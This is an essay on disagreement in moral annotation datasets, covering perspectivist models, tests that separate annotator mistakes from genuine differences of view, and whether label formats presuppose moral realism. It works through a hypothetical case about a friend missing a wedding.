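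This is good evidence that much of the disagreement in the corpus isn't random, but Ren and colleagues go further and call disagreement a learnable feature "instead of annotation noise". But an annotator who misunderstands an instruction in the same way every time is also predictable. Two annotators consistently preferred the answer "absent" for both care and fairness. They may set a high bar for calling something moral, or they may have been skimming, and the model heads trained on their labels would learn the habit either way. MACE has the opposite weakness, since it can treat a consistent dissenter as a spammer. Ren and colleagues had no information about the annotators' politics or backgrounds that might have helped explain the patterns.

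The model with separate heads was worse than plain BERT at predicting the aggregated labels. To get a single answer for each tweet, Ren and colleagues averaged the predictions of all 23 heads, including those of annotators who had never labelled tweets on the same topic. Davani and colleagues also combined all their heads, but by majority vote, and their results improved. One possible reason for the difference is that the annotators of the moral tweets worked in separate groups, some of which had few or no tweets in common.

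How researchers score a perspectivist model therefore matters. Suppose a model mixes up the two camps, predicting that the promise-keepers will defend Dana and the others will blame her. Its predictions match the soft label of 0.5 exactly but are wrong for all six annotators. Only a score for individual predictions would reveal the mistake. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites Plank's 2022 observation that most perspectivist papers still evaluated their models against aggregated labels. Such a test can penalise a model for preserving minority views, as it was designed to do.

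### What an annotator's background explains

If people of the same age, gender or race judged alike, researchers could predict someone's verdicts without their previous answers. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this with 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators on five tasks: judging how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text is. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with different information about the annotator.

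Giving the model each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions for annotators whose other labels were in the training data. Giving it an identification number for each annotator improved them much more, and adding the demographic details to the number made little further difference. The demographic details barely helped with new annotators, so the model had apparently learned little about how women or older people judge texts. The improvement from demographic details came mainly from annotators with a unique combination of characteristics, which worked like an identification number.

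The jury experiment fits this result. When Gordon and colleagues gave their model the annotators' groups but not their identities, the average error fell only from 0.90 to 0.81, less than a third of the full improvement. Even some of this reduction may have come from rare combinations of characteristics that identified individual annotators.

None of these tasks involves judging whether someone acted wrongly, and background may matter more on particular subjects. Fleisig and colleagues cite research in which race helped predict ratings of hate speech but gender and education didn't. Annotators' social media use and their views on whether toxic content is a problem were also good predictors. In Dana's case, one might learn more by asking annotators what they think about promises than by asking their age.

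Even when groups really differ, we can infer little about any one member. Suppose 60% of older annotators blame Dana and 40% of younger ones do. If we pick one person from each group at random, the older one will blame her and the younger one will defend her only 36% of the time. The reverse will happen 16% of the time, and they will agree the other 48%. Drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for their group is called the ecological fallacy.

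A system commits this fallacy if it represents older people with a single simulated "older person". Twelve seats for older annotators would then produce a vote of 12 to 0 against Dana, when 7 to 5 would be typical. Gordon and colleagues sample individual annotators for this reason and show the user how members of a group differ. They acknowledge that the final decision can still hide those differences. Sampling individuals also avoids the fallacy only when the model has their own labels, because it must predict a new person's judgments from group membership alone.

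### Few labels and little privacy

Many datasets have too few labels per annotator for these methods. Davani and colleagues had this problem with a dataset of emotions in Reddit posts, where 29 of the 82 annotators had given fewer than 1,000 labels. Using a separate head for each annotator did worse than training on majority labels for four of six emotions. After the researchers removed those 29 annotators, about a third of the people the method was meant to represent, separate heads did slightly better on four of six, though the results overlapped.

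Grouping similar annotators is a less drastic solution. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how often they agree and trains on each cluster's labels. It reports better results than either majority voting or modelling every annotator. In the example of the two camps, this would work perfectly with only two heads. But someone who shares the promise-keepers' views on friends but not on family could still be outvoted within their cluster.

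Researchers can also collect more labels from each person, but on a fixed budget that means recruiting fewer people. Fleisig and colleagues recommend a large pool of annotators and a limit on how many labels each can give, so that a few prolific workers don't dominate the dataset. With a budget for 10,000 verdicts, researchers could get 200 from each of 50 people, which might be enough to model each person individually, or 10 from each of 1,000, which would better represent the public.

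Detailed records also threaten annotators' privacy. The unique combinations of characteristics that helped Llama 3 recognise annotators could also help a person recognise them, and moral verdicts can reveal political or religious views. Davani and colleagues warn that the risk is greater when the pool of annotators is small, and they recommend releasing individual labels only in anonymised form and with consent. Gordon and colleagues suggest differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit how much anyone can learn about one person from a dataset or model. They also want researchers to warn annotators that others might recover their details. Fleisig and colleagues add that collecting more data from minority groups places a burden on them, which is hard to justify if they don't get a better service in return.

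### Whose labels should count?

Keeping everyone's labels postpones the decision about whose to follow. Davani and colleagues suggest that users who need a single answer could apply MACE to the predicted verdicts, which would bring back the assumption that one of the two camps is unreliable. They also warn that choosing heads by how well they predict the majority could marginalise dissenters more than an ordinary vote does.

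Fleisig and colleagues argue that perspectivist researchers often avoid taking a position on how much weight each annotator's judgment should get. They describe a range of options from "democratic", where everyone's view counts, as when a community sets its own norms, to "expert-driven", where trained annotators have more say, as in medical diagnosis. They count lived experience as a kind of expertise, so the people a slur targets may deserve more weight in judging whether it is hateful.

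That argument is strongest when some annotators know something that others don't. If Dana's friends come from a community where missing a wedding insults the family, members of that community understand better than outsiders what her absence meant. The argument is less helpful with the two camps, who know the same facts but rank promises and income differently, so giving one camp more seats on the jury would amount to taking its side.

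Researchers also have to decide which views to leave out. A picture of a painted bird can reasonably be labelled "bird" or "painting", but not "cat", and Fleisig and colleagues say that such limits are much harder to set for social norms. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a user who selects racist jurors will get a racist classifier. They propose that organisations publish the composition of their juries so that the people affected can object, but someone would still have to judge the objections.

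Personalisation could give each user the verdict of annotators who think as they do. Dana would hear that she did nothing wrong, while Priya would hear that Dana had wronged her. Fleisig and colleagues argue that this replaces the problem with the question of when personalisation is appropriate, since it could reinforce a user's false beliefs.

They are more hopeful about systems that can give richer answers than a single label. If one person wants a chatbot's reply to be concise and another wants it not to be discriminatory, one reply can satisfy both. Asked about Dana, a chatbot could explain why some people would blame her and others wouldn't. A self-driving car can't do this, so its designers would still have to choose the jury.

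## How can a mistake be told from a real difference of view?

Perspectivist models learn from every annotator's labels, including the careless ones. To remove mistakes while keeping real disagreement, researchers need more evidence about individual labels than a vote count provides. They can ask annotators again, ask for reasons, supply missing facts, let annotators discuss the item, or check whether the same people agree with each other on other items. But what counts as a mistake depends on the instructions annotators were given.

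### Opinions and rules

In 2022, Röttger and colleagues distinguished two kinds of annotation guidelines. Annotators are meant to answer from their own beliefs under descriptive guidelines and to apply a rule under prescriptive ones.

Tom's sincere answer of "not wrong" about Dana is correct if the guidelines call for his opinion. But if they require him to answer "wrong" whenever someone breaks an explicit promise, except in an emergency, the same answer, given for the same reasons, is an annotation error, because a job interview isn't an emergency. Tom could admit the error without changing his mind about Dana.

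The task in *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the prescriptive kind. Annotators used a checklist to decide whether a German text uses moral values to support a demand. Two annotators with a background in linguistics classified each passage, with a kappa of 0.71, and an expert resolved their disagreements. Three experts later rechecked the test passages first labelled non-moralizing and reclassified 278. Calling the earlier labels errors is reasonable because the experts had a definition to compare them with. However, Becker and colleagues describe the task as inherently subjective, and the experts' understanding of the definition may have changed between rounds.

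A rule can produce agreement without changing anyone's moral views. All ten annotators might correctly apply the rule about promises and vote against Dana, while their own opinions still split six to four. If the rule is bad, the label is morally wrong even though all ten annotators applied the rule correctly.

Some guidelines don't make clear whether annotators should give their own opinions or apply a rule. Unless the researchers decided beforehand which they wanted, they have no good basis for calling an unusual answer an error. The tests below assume descriptive guidelines, under which annotators give their own opinions and a mistake is a verdict that doesn't express what the annotator thinks about the item as written.

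### Asking the same person again

Intra-annotator agreement is how often a person gives the same answer to the same item on different occasions. In *Consistency is key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues use it to separate sources of label variation. If two people disagree about Dana but each might give the opposite answer next week, their disagreement is weak evidence that their outlooks differ. If each keeps giving their original answer, a random slip is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

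The test can give different results for different tasks. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two pieces of text were on a five-point scale. They agreed poorly about similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33. But when they rated the same pairs again after a delay, in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. The annotators seem to have had consistent but different standards. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) reports a smaller gap between people's consistency with themselves and their agreement with others. Ratings of images had a correlation of 0.79 with the same person's ratings five months later, and about 0.67 with other people's. Some of the disagreement there therefore reflects variation in each person's own ratings.

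*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) asked people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, given facts such as how long each had waited and how many years of life each would gain. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked a larger group to make similar kidney choices.

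| Study | Interval | People | How often answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | 6–8 days | 288 | 14% switched sides (8% to 20%, depending on the dilemma) |
| Boerstler and colleagues, uncontroversial choices | Up to ten sessions in two weeks | 52 | At most 1% of answers differed from the person's usual one |
| Boerstler and colleagues, controversial choices | Up to ten sessions in two weeks | 52 | 12% to 14% of answers differed from the person's usual one |
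| Keswani and colleagues | Three to five sessions in up to two weeks | 404 | 6% to 20%, depending on the choice |

The 14% in the dilemmas row is how often people gave different answers on two occasions, while the 14% in the controversial kidney row is how often they departed from their usual answer. Someone who departs from her usual answer 14% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86), so the controversial kidney choices were less stable than the dilemmas.

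Even so, instability can't account for most of the disagreement about kidneys. On one controversial choice, 53% of all answers favoured the first patient, so two answers from different people would differ about half the time. Allowing for some people being much less stable than others, two answers from the same person would differ only about 20% of the time. If everyone had been choosing at random, the two figures would be the same.

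Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each session. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible choices, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. Models trained on answers from a perfectly consistent rule agreed on only 89%, so much of the apparent inconsistency within a person comes from the models. The models used to compare different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, which probably made them more precise and the difference between 80% and 73% smaller.

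### Why an answer changes

A changed answer may come from a slip, indecision or a change of mind. The kidney study has some evidence against slips. After each choice, a window told participants which patient they were about to give the kidney to and let them go back, which they did in fewer than 2% of trials. People may confirm such windows out of habit, but the response times also suggest that participants weren't careless. On one controversial choice, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they didn't.

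Indecision better explains why people's answers changed. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each fact about the patients, and found that their answers were less stable when those weights made the two patients nearly equal. As with an annotator who finds Dana's case close, neither answer is an annotation error, but recording either one as a settled view would be misleading.

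In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked the same questions a third time to look for lasting changes of mind, and 241 people remained in the analysis. People who had switched sides once had about five times the odds of switching again. Only 19% of the first round of switches came from people who said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about any of the dilemmas. They conclude that the changes mostly didn't last, and so were probably not responses to reasons.

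The evidence is mixed, because a rough calculation suggests that some of the changes lasted for at least another week. Suppose someone always has an 80% chance of answering that Dana was "not wrong", and each answer is independent. If her first two answers differ, either order is equally likely. Her third answer then has an 80% chance of differing from the second if the second was "wrong", and a 20% chance if it was "not wrong", which averages to 50%. The average is the same for any fixed tendency, so if nobody's view had really changed, about half of the people who switched once should have switched back. The published odds imply that only about a third did. The calculation ignores people who chose "neither".

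A lasting change in a person's answers is not necessarily a reasoned one. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. These participants might have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a designer would want to follow their later answers. Or they might have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case the designer would want to follow their earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which happened, even over several sessions, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

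Asking the same question again also doesn't catch mistakes that people make consistently. Someone who thinks the "wrong" button means "Dana was wronged" will give the same incorrect answer every time. The wording can also influence the answer in the same way each time. *Moral framing effects within subjects* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2021) reports that the same person's moral judgments can change with how a question is framed. Rewording the question is therefore a stricter test, provided the new wording doesn't change the facts.

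In practice, researchers can repeat only a small share of items. If an annotator changes 14% of her answers on 50 repeated items, the margin of error is about ±10 percentage points, which is too wide to show whether she is less reliable than a colleague. Repeating the same 50 items with 100 annotators would still give a good estimate of how often annotators change their answers across the dataset.

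### Asking for reasons

Asking annotators for their reasons can reveal mistakes that asking the same question again would miss. If an annotator defends Dana because "she had already declined the invitation", he has misread the item, even if he gives the same answer every time.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure for their dataset, VariErr. Their task was to judge whether one sentence is true, false or undetermined, given another. It works as follows:

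1. Four annotators label 500 items. They can give an item more than one label, and they write a one-sentence explanation for each label.
2. At least a month later, each annotator sees all the labels and explanations without names, including their own, and judges whether each explanation makes sense for its label.
3. A label counts as an error if everyone who gave it has rejected their own explanation.

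The annotators wrote 1,933 explanations and made 7,732 judgments of them in the second round. The table shows what remained when the researchers kept only the explanations that their writers still accepted, or only those that at least two of the other three annotators accepted.

| Explanations kept | Number | Different labels per item | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
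| Accepted by the writer | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Accepted by at least two colleagues | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The middle row is the most informative. Annotators withdrew about one explanation in nine, and agreement rose noticeably, so part of the original disagreement was error by their own standards. But the items still had 1.5 different labels on average, so much of the disagreement was not error by those standards. Both the withdrawal rate and the number of labels per item might be lower on ordinary data, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

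The further rise to 0.69 is weaker evidence of error. Removing explanations that most colleagues reject tends to raise agreement whether or not those explanations are mistaken. For the label "undetermined", 153 explanations failed at least one of the two checks. In 92 of these cases, the colleagues rejected the explanation but its writer stood by it. In a moral dataset, explanations like these would include sincere dissent.

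Even when annotators reject their own explanation, it wasn't necessarily wrong. One item says that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and asks whether preprints can cost as much as $5. An annotator answered that this was false, because the text gives a price of 5 or 6 cents. Two of the other three annotators accepted this explanation, but the person who wrote it later rejected it. This was probably a correction, since a minimum price doesn't rule out a higher one. On a less clear item, an annotator might instead have deferred to an explanation that sounded more confident.

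Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether programs could find the errors without the second round, by having them rank the labels from most to least suspicious. Among the 100 labels to which a small language model had given the lowest probabilities during training, only about 24 were errors, compared with 15 in a random 100. This is weak support for the assumption that labels a model gives low probability are mistakes, which Mokhberian and colleagues used to justify their filtering of moral labels. When GPT-4 ranked the labels with access to the explanations, 46 of its top 100 were errors. A ranking based on the other annotators' judgments had 47, so even people who had read the explanations were often wrong about which labels the original annotators would withdraw.

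### What carries over to moral verdicts

Asking people to check their own explanations is the part of VariErr that carries over best to moral items. The annotator who thought Dana had declined the invitation would probably withdraw his verdict after rereading the story, while Tom would keep his.

Other annotators' judgments are harder to use on moral questions. When they reject an explanation in VariErr, they are often applying a shared idea of what follows from a sentence. If they reject "her career matters more than a party", they may rank the two differently. Discarding the verdict for that reason would amount to majority voting again. Han and colleagues took this risk in NormLens, where one reviewer's disagreement was enough to remove a verdict.

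The question annotators answer also matters. If Tom were asked whether an explanation makes sense for its label, he could accept "she had promised to come" as a sensible reason for answering "wrong" and still think other considerations outweigh it. If most annotators approved both sides' explanations, it would suggest that they understand the case but weigh it differently. If nobody could make sense of an explanation, researchers would have a good reason to ask its writer what she meant.

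People's reasons also predict their labels less well when they are weighing values. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), which uses VariErr and a similar dataset, found that two annotators who gave the same type of explanation for a sentence usually chose the same label. In Dana's case, two people can both mention the promise and the interview and reach opposite verdicts, so a researcher who sorted their explanations by topic would find no difference between them.

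People can be wrong about their own reasons. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note this limitation of asking participants why they changed their minds. An annotator who clicked at random can still write a plausible explanation. Asking for the explanation at the same time as the label helps, because the annotator has no earlier label to defend, but the explanation may still be inaccurate.

### Adding the missing facts

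Annotators may have disagreed about Dana because they imagined different facts. Researchers can ask them what they assumed, then write new versions of the item that state those facts. In one, Dana calls a week ahead and has been out of work for a year. In the other, she has a secure job and doesn't call or turn up.

If nearly everyone defends Dana in the first version and blames Dana in the second, the original disagreement was mostly about what had happened. If both versions still divide people six to four, with the same people on each side, missing facts don't explain the disagreement. Many results would fall between these two. For example, the extra facts might change the minds of two of the four dissenters but not the other two.

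Such an experiment needs a control group that answers the original item twice, because some people will change their answers even without new facts. Suppose 100 annotators split 60 to 40, and 10% of each side switches the second time. The new count is 58 to 42. A similar shift after adding facts would therefore be no evidence that the facts mattered.

There is indirect evidence that differences in interpretation and in moral judgment tend to occur together. In *OrigamIM* (Allein and Moens, 2024), five workers read each of 2,018 sentences from a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. They wrote down what they thought the sentence meant and described any moral judgment it implied about the people it mentioned. One sentence begins "I hear a lot about adults job jumping nowadays just to get bigger wages" and ends "and honestly?" One worker understood only that adults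 were changing jobs for more money, while another read it as a warning that the pursuit of capital isn't worth a moral sacrifice.

Across the dataset, the more two workers' paraphrases of a sentence differed, the more the moral judgments they found in it tended to differ, with a moderately strong correlation of 0.52. However, Allein and Moens compared paraphrases by how many words they shared, so two paraphrases could score as different even if they meant the same thing. The workers were also describing the judgment they thought the writer had made, which was not necessarily their own. The study therefore suggests that different readings contribute to moral disagreement, but it does not show how often a clearer text would end it.

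Adding facts to a story also creates a new item. If everyone agrees that it was fine for Dana to miss the wedding after calling ahead, that verdict applies only to the version in which she called. It can't replace the label on the original story, whose readers still don't know whether she called. Researchers could get almost any majority they wanted by choosing which facts to add. The most accurate approach is to publish both versions with their own labels and mark the original as incomplete.

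### Letting annotators discuss the item

In a discussion, someone who noticed the words "had promised" can point them out to someone who didn't. People can also change their moral views for good reasons. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite research in which participants revised a moral belief after reading a strong counterargument, or after realising it conflicted with a general principle they accepted.

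But people also move towards a group's view without hearing any argument. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants who saw only how a forum had split changed their verdict or lost confidence three times as often as the control group. If ten annotators discuss Dana and go from a 6–4 split to 9–1, the three who switched could have heard a good argument or could simply not have wanted to hold out.

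Researchers could help separate these explanations by showing one group the arguments without the vote count and another only the vote count. If people who read the arguments change their answers as much as people in a live discussion, pressure to conform is probably not the main cause. Everyone should answer in private before and after, and again a few weeks later, when the group is no longer present. VariErr's second round resembles the arguments-only group, because annotators saw anonymous explanations and didn't have to reach a joint decision. Weber-Genzel and colleagues left out names to reduce group dynamics, though annotators could still count how many explanations supported each label.

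The direction in which annotators change their votes is also informative. If nine annotators overlook the promise and one points it out, the nine might all switch to that annotator's judgment. Conformity to the majority can't explain that shift, although deference to a confident speaker could.

Asking people whether discussion persuaded them is of limited use. In the study of dilemmas, 16% of participants said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about at least one dilemma, but some of them had given the same ratings every time.

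Discussion among annotators is most informative when they still disagree afterwards. If they have gone through a story together, corrected one another's misreadings and heard both sides, and they still split six to four in private, error is an unlikely explanation. Agreement after discussion is harder to interpret, and researchers who keep only the final verdict lose the information they need to do so.

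### Checking who sides with whom

Researchers who have kept individual labels can run another test without contacting the annotators again. Suppose Tom and Nora each disagree with the majority on 20% of 200 items. If their disagreements were independent random slips, both should disagree with the majority on about 4% of the items, or 8. If both do so on 30, something other than chance probably connects their answers.

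Two annotators who often dissent together needn't share an outlook, because everyone makes more mistakes on hard items. Suppose nobody errs on 100 easy items, and each person errs on 40% of another 100. Tom and Nora will then dissent together on about 16 items even if they have no outlook in common. A fair test therefore compares them with other pairs on the same items. If Tom dissents with Nora far more often than with anyone else who dissents as often as she does, difficulty alone can't be the reason.

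*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate how much variation in labels comes from difficult items, how much from individual annotators' general tendencies, and how much from particular pairs of annotators who tend to agree or disagree with each other. In its case study, some pairs consistently agreed or disagreed even after the model had accounted for the other two sources. The paper concludes that the disagreement is systematic and doesn't look like random noise around a common answer.

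Such patterns don't have to match demographic groups. *Who and What?* (2026) finds that label variation may depend more on how individuals respond to certain items than on annotators' characteristics or the items alone. This matches the earlier results of Orlikowski and colleagues, whose model learned much more from annotators' individual IDs than from their age, gender, race and education. Researchers who compare only demographic groups, such as men and women or old and young, could therefore miss a real difference of view.

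Structure in the disagreement is good evidence against random slips, but people can also share a mistake. Workers who misunderstand the same English idiom will give matching answers on every item that contains it, and workers who copy from each other will match too. Conversely, someone with a considered but unusual view about weddings may agree with the majority on everything else, and a single dissent in 200 items looks exactly like a slip.

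### The wedding, tested

Suppose the ten annotators gave their own opinions on Dana, and the researchers apply these tests to all ten. Testing only the minority would bias the result. If 100 people truly split 60 to 40 and 5% of each side click the wrong button, the recorded vote is 59 to 41. Three of the 41 minority votes and two of the 59 majority votes are mistakes. Correcting only the three in the minority would give 62 to 38, which is further from the true split than the uncorrected count.

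When asked again a month later, one of the four annotators who defended Dana answers "wrong". She is surprised by her earlier verdict and says she must have clicked the wrong button. One of the six who blamed Dana also changes his answer, but he says he found the case close both times. Only she made an annotation error, though a single label describes his view badly.

When the researchers ask for reasons, a second defender writes that Dana had declined the invitation, then rereads the story and withdraws his verdict. With these two corrections, and counting the undecided annotator's original answer, the vote is eight to two.

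A third defender had assumed that Dana called Priya in advance. When he learns that she didn't, he blames her. His first answer wasn't an error, because the story didn't say whether she had called, so the researchers write a second version in which she does. In the version where she doesn't, the vote is now nine to one.

Only Tom is left. He gives the same answer every time, however the researchers word the question. He recounts the story correctly, and he knows that Dana had promised to come and didn't call. He thinks a good friend should forgive a missed party when someone's livelihood is at stake. After listening to the other nine, he acknowledges that Priya was hurt but doesn't change his mind. His verdicts on other items fit the same priorities. For example, he blames Leo for helping a friend instead of taking a job his family needed.

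Tom's verdict shows no sign of annotation error, and recording it as noise would misrepresent his view. But Omar, who blames Dana, passes the same tests. He has read the story just as carefully, his answers are just as stable, and he can explain why a promise to a friend should come before an interview. A committed defender of a cruel custom could pass every test too. If there is one correct answer about Dana, either Tom or Omar is in moral error, and the researchers cannot tell which from what they have collected.

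## Does the choice of label commit anyone to a view about moral truth?

Tom thinks Dana did nothing wrong, Omar thinks she did, and careful testing finds no annotation error in either verdict. A dataset that records only "wrong" seems to take Omar's side, and one that records both verdicts seems to treat the question as having no single right answer. This suggests an argument that each kind of label comes with a theory of morality:

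1. Researchers can justify a majority label only as an estimate of the correct answer.
2. Such an estimate makes sense only if there is a correct answer.
3. So researchers who collapse disagreement into one label presuppose moral realism, and researchers who keep the disagreement presuppose that realism is false.

Parts of this argument appear in print. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that anyone who uses a benchmark to measure how ethical an AI system is tacitly assumes that moral facts exist and that people can know them. Basile and colleagues write that aggregated datasets reflect "single-truth assumptions". Step 2 is hard to deny, but step 1 is false, and step 3 wouldn't follow even if step 1 were true.

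### Majority labels without moral truth

The label "wrong" can be short for "six of these ten annotators blamed Dana", which is true whether or not Dana did anything wrong. A pollster can likewise report who is leading without thinking that the leader deserves to win. Delphi's developers say they mean their labels roughly as reports of this kind.

A majority vote can also be a fair way to decide what to do. Fleisig and colleagues point out that people have combined opinions democratically by majority vote for thousands of years. If ten friends vote on whether to invite Dana to a wedding and she loses six to four, the four can accept the result as fair and still think the six are mistaken about her.

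Annotators are a poor choice of voters, though. Fleisig and colleagues note that Mechanical Turk workers are younger and more often white than the US population, and that a model's decisions affect some people much more than others. The justification for voting also relies on the moral claim that the procedure is fair. Someone who thinks all moral claims are false would have to support voting for another reason, such as convenience.

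Even researchers who treat the majority as an estimate of the correct answer needn't be realists. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Realism, Moral*, defines realism as the view that people who make moral judgments are trying to report moral facts and that some of these judgments are true. The realism in step 3 adds that the facts don't depend on what anyone thinks. As with the jury theorems, a community's shared standard is enough to define the correct answer, and a relativist can accept that the majority is estimating that answer.

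### Can there be a benchmark for ethics?

LaCroix and Luccioni are mainly concerned with scores. Their example is the Moral Machine, because its data could be used to test how closely a car's software matches the average visitor's choices. They object that the data describe how people say they would act, which does not establish how a car ought to act. A high score would show only that the software agrees with a particular set of people.

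This criticism is sound and helps in reading published results. A paper could use the same label to report that "the model agrees with most of these workers on 96% of items", which requires no moral facts, or that "the model gives the ethical answer 96% of the time", which requires some standard of correctness beyond the workers' answers.

LaCroix and Luccioni argue that benchmarking ethics is impossible. If moral realism is false, they say, there is no ground truth to compare a model with. But one alternative to realism they list is that ethics is a function of social conventions. If that is right, researchers could compare a model's answers with those conventions.

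LaCroix and Luccioni also cite LaCroix's earlier claim that "moral dilemmas have no right answer, by design". Their examples include two versions of a case in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, you can stop it only by pushing someone off a bridge into its path. Some utilitarians would act in both cases, a Kantian would refuse at least to push, and most people say they would act only in the first. Philosophers use such cases to bring out conflicts between theories, but a conflict doesn't show that no answer is right. A utilitarian who is also a moral realist thinks there is a right answer. The claim fits Scruples, another of their examples, even less well, because its "dilemmas" are random pairs of everyday actions that nobody designed to be unanswerable.

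Their last argument applies even if moral facts exist. No dataset can cover every situation a system might encounter, and a mistake in a rare situation can do serious harm. That is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of good conduct, but it applies equally to medical diagnosis benchmarks, whose items plainly have correct answers.

LaCroix and Luccioni recommend that researchers talk about values instead of ethics. Values always belong to someone, so a researcher who reports a test of values has to say whose values were tested. This advice is useful, and researchers can follow it whether they use hard or soft labels.

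### Realists who keep disagreement

A moral realist may want to keep split verdicts because they are evidence that a case is hard to judge. If 98 out of 100 people condemn one action and only 60 condemn another, she can infer that the second is probably harder, and avoid penalising a model heavily for getting it wrong.

She could also treat a soft label of 0.6 as her degree of confidence that Dana was wrong. This confidence would be well calibrated if, of all the actions that 60% of annotators called wrong, 60% really were wrong. Nobody can check this without an independent list of right answers, and there is no general reason to expect the two numbers to match. Even if they matched at first, a philosopher might publish a convincing argument that promises to friends outweigh job interviews. A realist who read it might raise her confidence to 95%, while the share of the public who blame Dana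 stayed at 60%.

Another reason comes from work on disagreement between equally capable people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes a principle that Sarah McGrath proposed in 2008: you don't know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than that you are. Omar knows that Tom read the story as carefully as he did. On this principle, Omar doesn't *know* that Dana was wrong, even if she was, and a dataset that reports only his verdict makes the matter look more certain than it is. The principle has less force for a 97–3 split, because McGrath treats being an outlier as a reason not to regard someone as equally reliable. Other philosophers think Omar may stay confident, and they point out that the principle seems to undermine itself, since capable people reject it.

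Relativists can collapse disagreement. In the example of the two communities, a relativist could label Dana's case "wrong" for the community where missing a wedding insults the family and "not wrong" for the other, using the majority view of each community's members. The relativist could even use a noise model within each community.

### What a label means under each theory

Expressivists hold that moral claims express attitudes, such as disapproval, rather than describing facts. Error theorists hold that moral claims are meant to describe objective moral facts, but that no such facts exist, so every claim that something is right or wrong is false. The philosopher John Mackie defended error theory in 1977.

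The table shows what each kind of label could mean to a supporter of each theory.

| Practice | Realism | Relativism | Expressivism | Error theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter (keep only items with near-agreement) | A truth most people can recognise, unless they share a prejudice | A standard that the annotators' groups share | An attitude nearly all annotators share | A belief nearly all annotators share |
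| Majority label | A best guess at the truth, if most people judge such items well | Evidence of a group's standard, if the annotators belong to one group | The more common attitude | The more common belief |
| Soft label | Evidence of difficulty, or a degree of confidence | A mixture of standards, or of good and bad applications of one | How attitudes are spread | How common each belief is |
| Individual labels | Each person's true or false judgment | Each person's judgment, true or false by their own standards | Each person's attitude | Who holds which belief |

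Any label format can be combined with any theory of morality, so one can't infer a researcher's theory from the format of the labels, though some combinations are odd. An error theorist believes that nothing is morally wrong or morally permissible. If she wanted a model to give literally true answers, she would train it to output "not wrong" for everything, including kicking a dog, and she would have to add that this output doesn't mean kicking a dog is morally permissible. If she uses ordinary labels, she must be using them to study what people believe or to make the model behave acceptably.

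Researchers do commit themselves to a view about moral truth when they interpret the labels. If they have ruled out annotation error and still count Tom's verdict as a mistake about Dana, they claim she was wrong by some standard that applies to him. If they say Tom and Omar are both right, they deny that Dana's case has one answer that holds for everyone.

### From disagreement to the denial of moral facts

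Some philosophers have argued that moral disagreement shows there are no objective moral facts. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, rejects the simplest version of this argument. The ancient Greeks thought slavery was permissible and we don't, but they may have been mistaken, so the disagreement doesn't show that there is no truth about slavery.

Mackie observed that moral codes vary between societies, between periods, and between groups within a society. He attributed scientific disagreement to inadequate evidence, but argued that moral differences are easier to explain as products of how people live than as badly distorted perceptions of objective values. For example, he thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round.

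The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Mackie's explanation does without moral facts but doesn't rule them out, since people might approve of monogamy because of how they live whether or not monogamy is objectively good. To count directly against realism, the explanation needs a further premise, for example that people can discover moral facts under favourable conditions. Realism would then predict agreement under those conditions, and persistent disagreement would be evidence against it. A realist could reply that moral facts are beyond our reach, but Enoch says that inaccessible facts would be little comfort to a realist.

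Most realists try to explain the disagreement instead. In 1988, Richard Boyd noted that moral disputes often start from disputes about nonmoral facts. People may disagree about the death penalty, for instance, because they disagree about its effects. David Brink argued in 1989 that many people also haven't thought systematically about their moral views, which allows inconsistencies and biases to survive. People may also disagree because some moral questions are hard.

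Enoch doubts that correcting factual beliefs would be enough to end moral disagreement. He suggests that teaching a Nazi about the physiology of pain wouldn't make him support human rights. Self-interest matters more, in his view. Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that people should give almost all their money to famine relief. Even if they are right, it is easy to see why most people disagree, since agreeing would mean either giving up most of what they own or thinking of themselves as terrible people. Self-interest also helps explain why people disagree more about morality than about mathematics, where they usually have less at stake.

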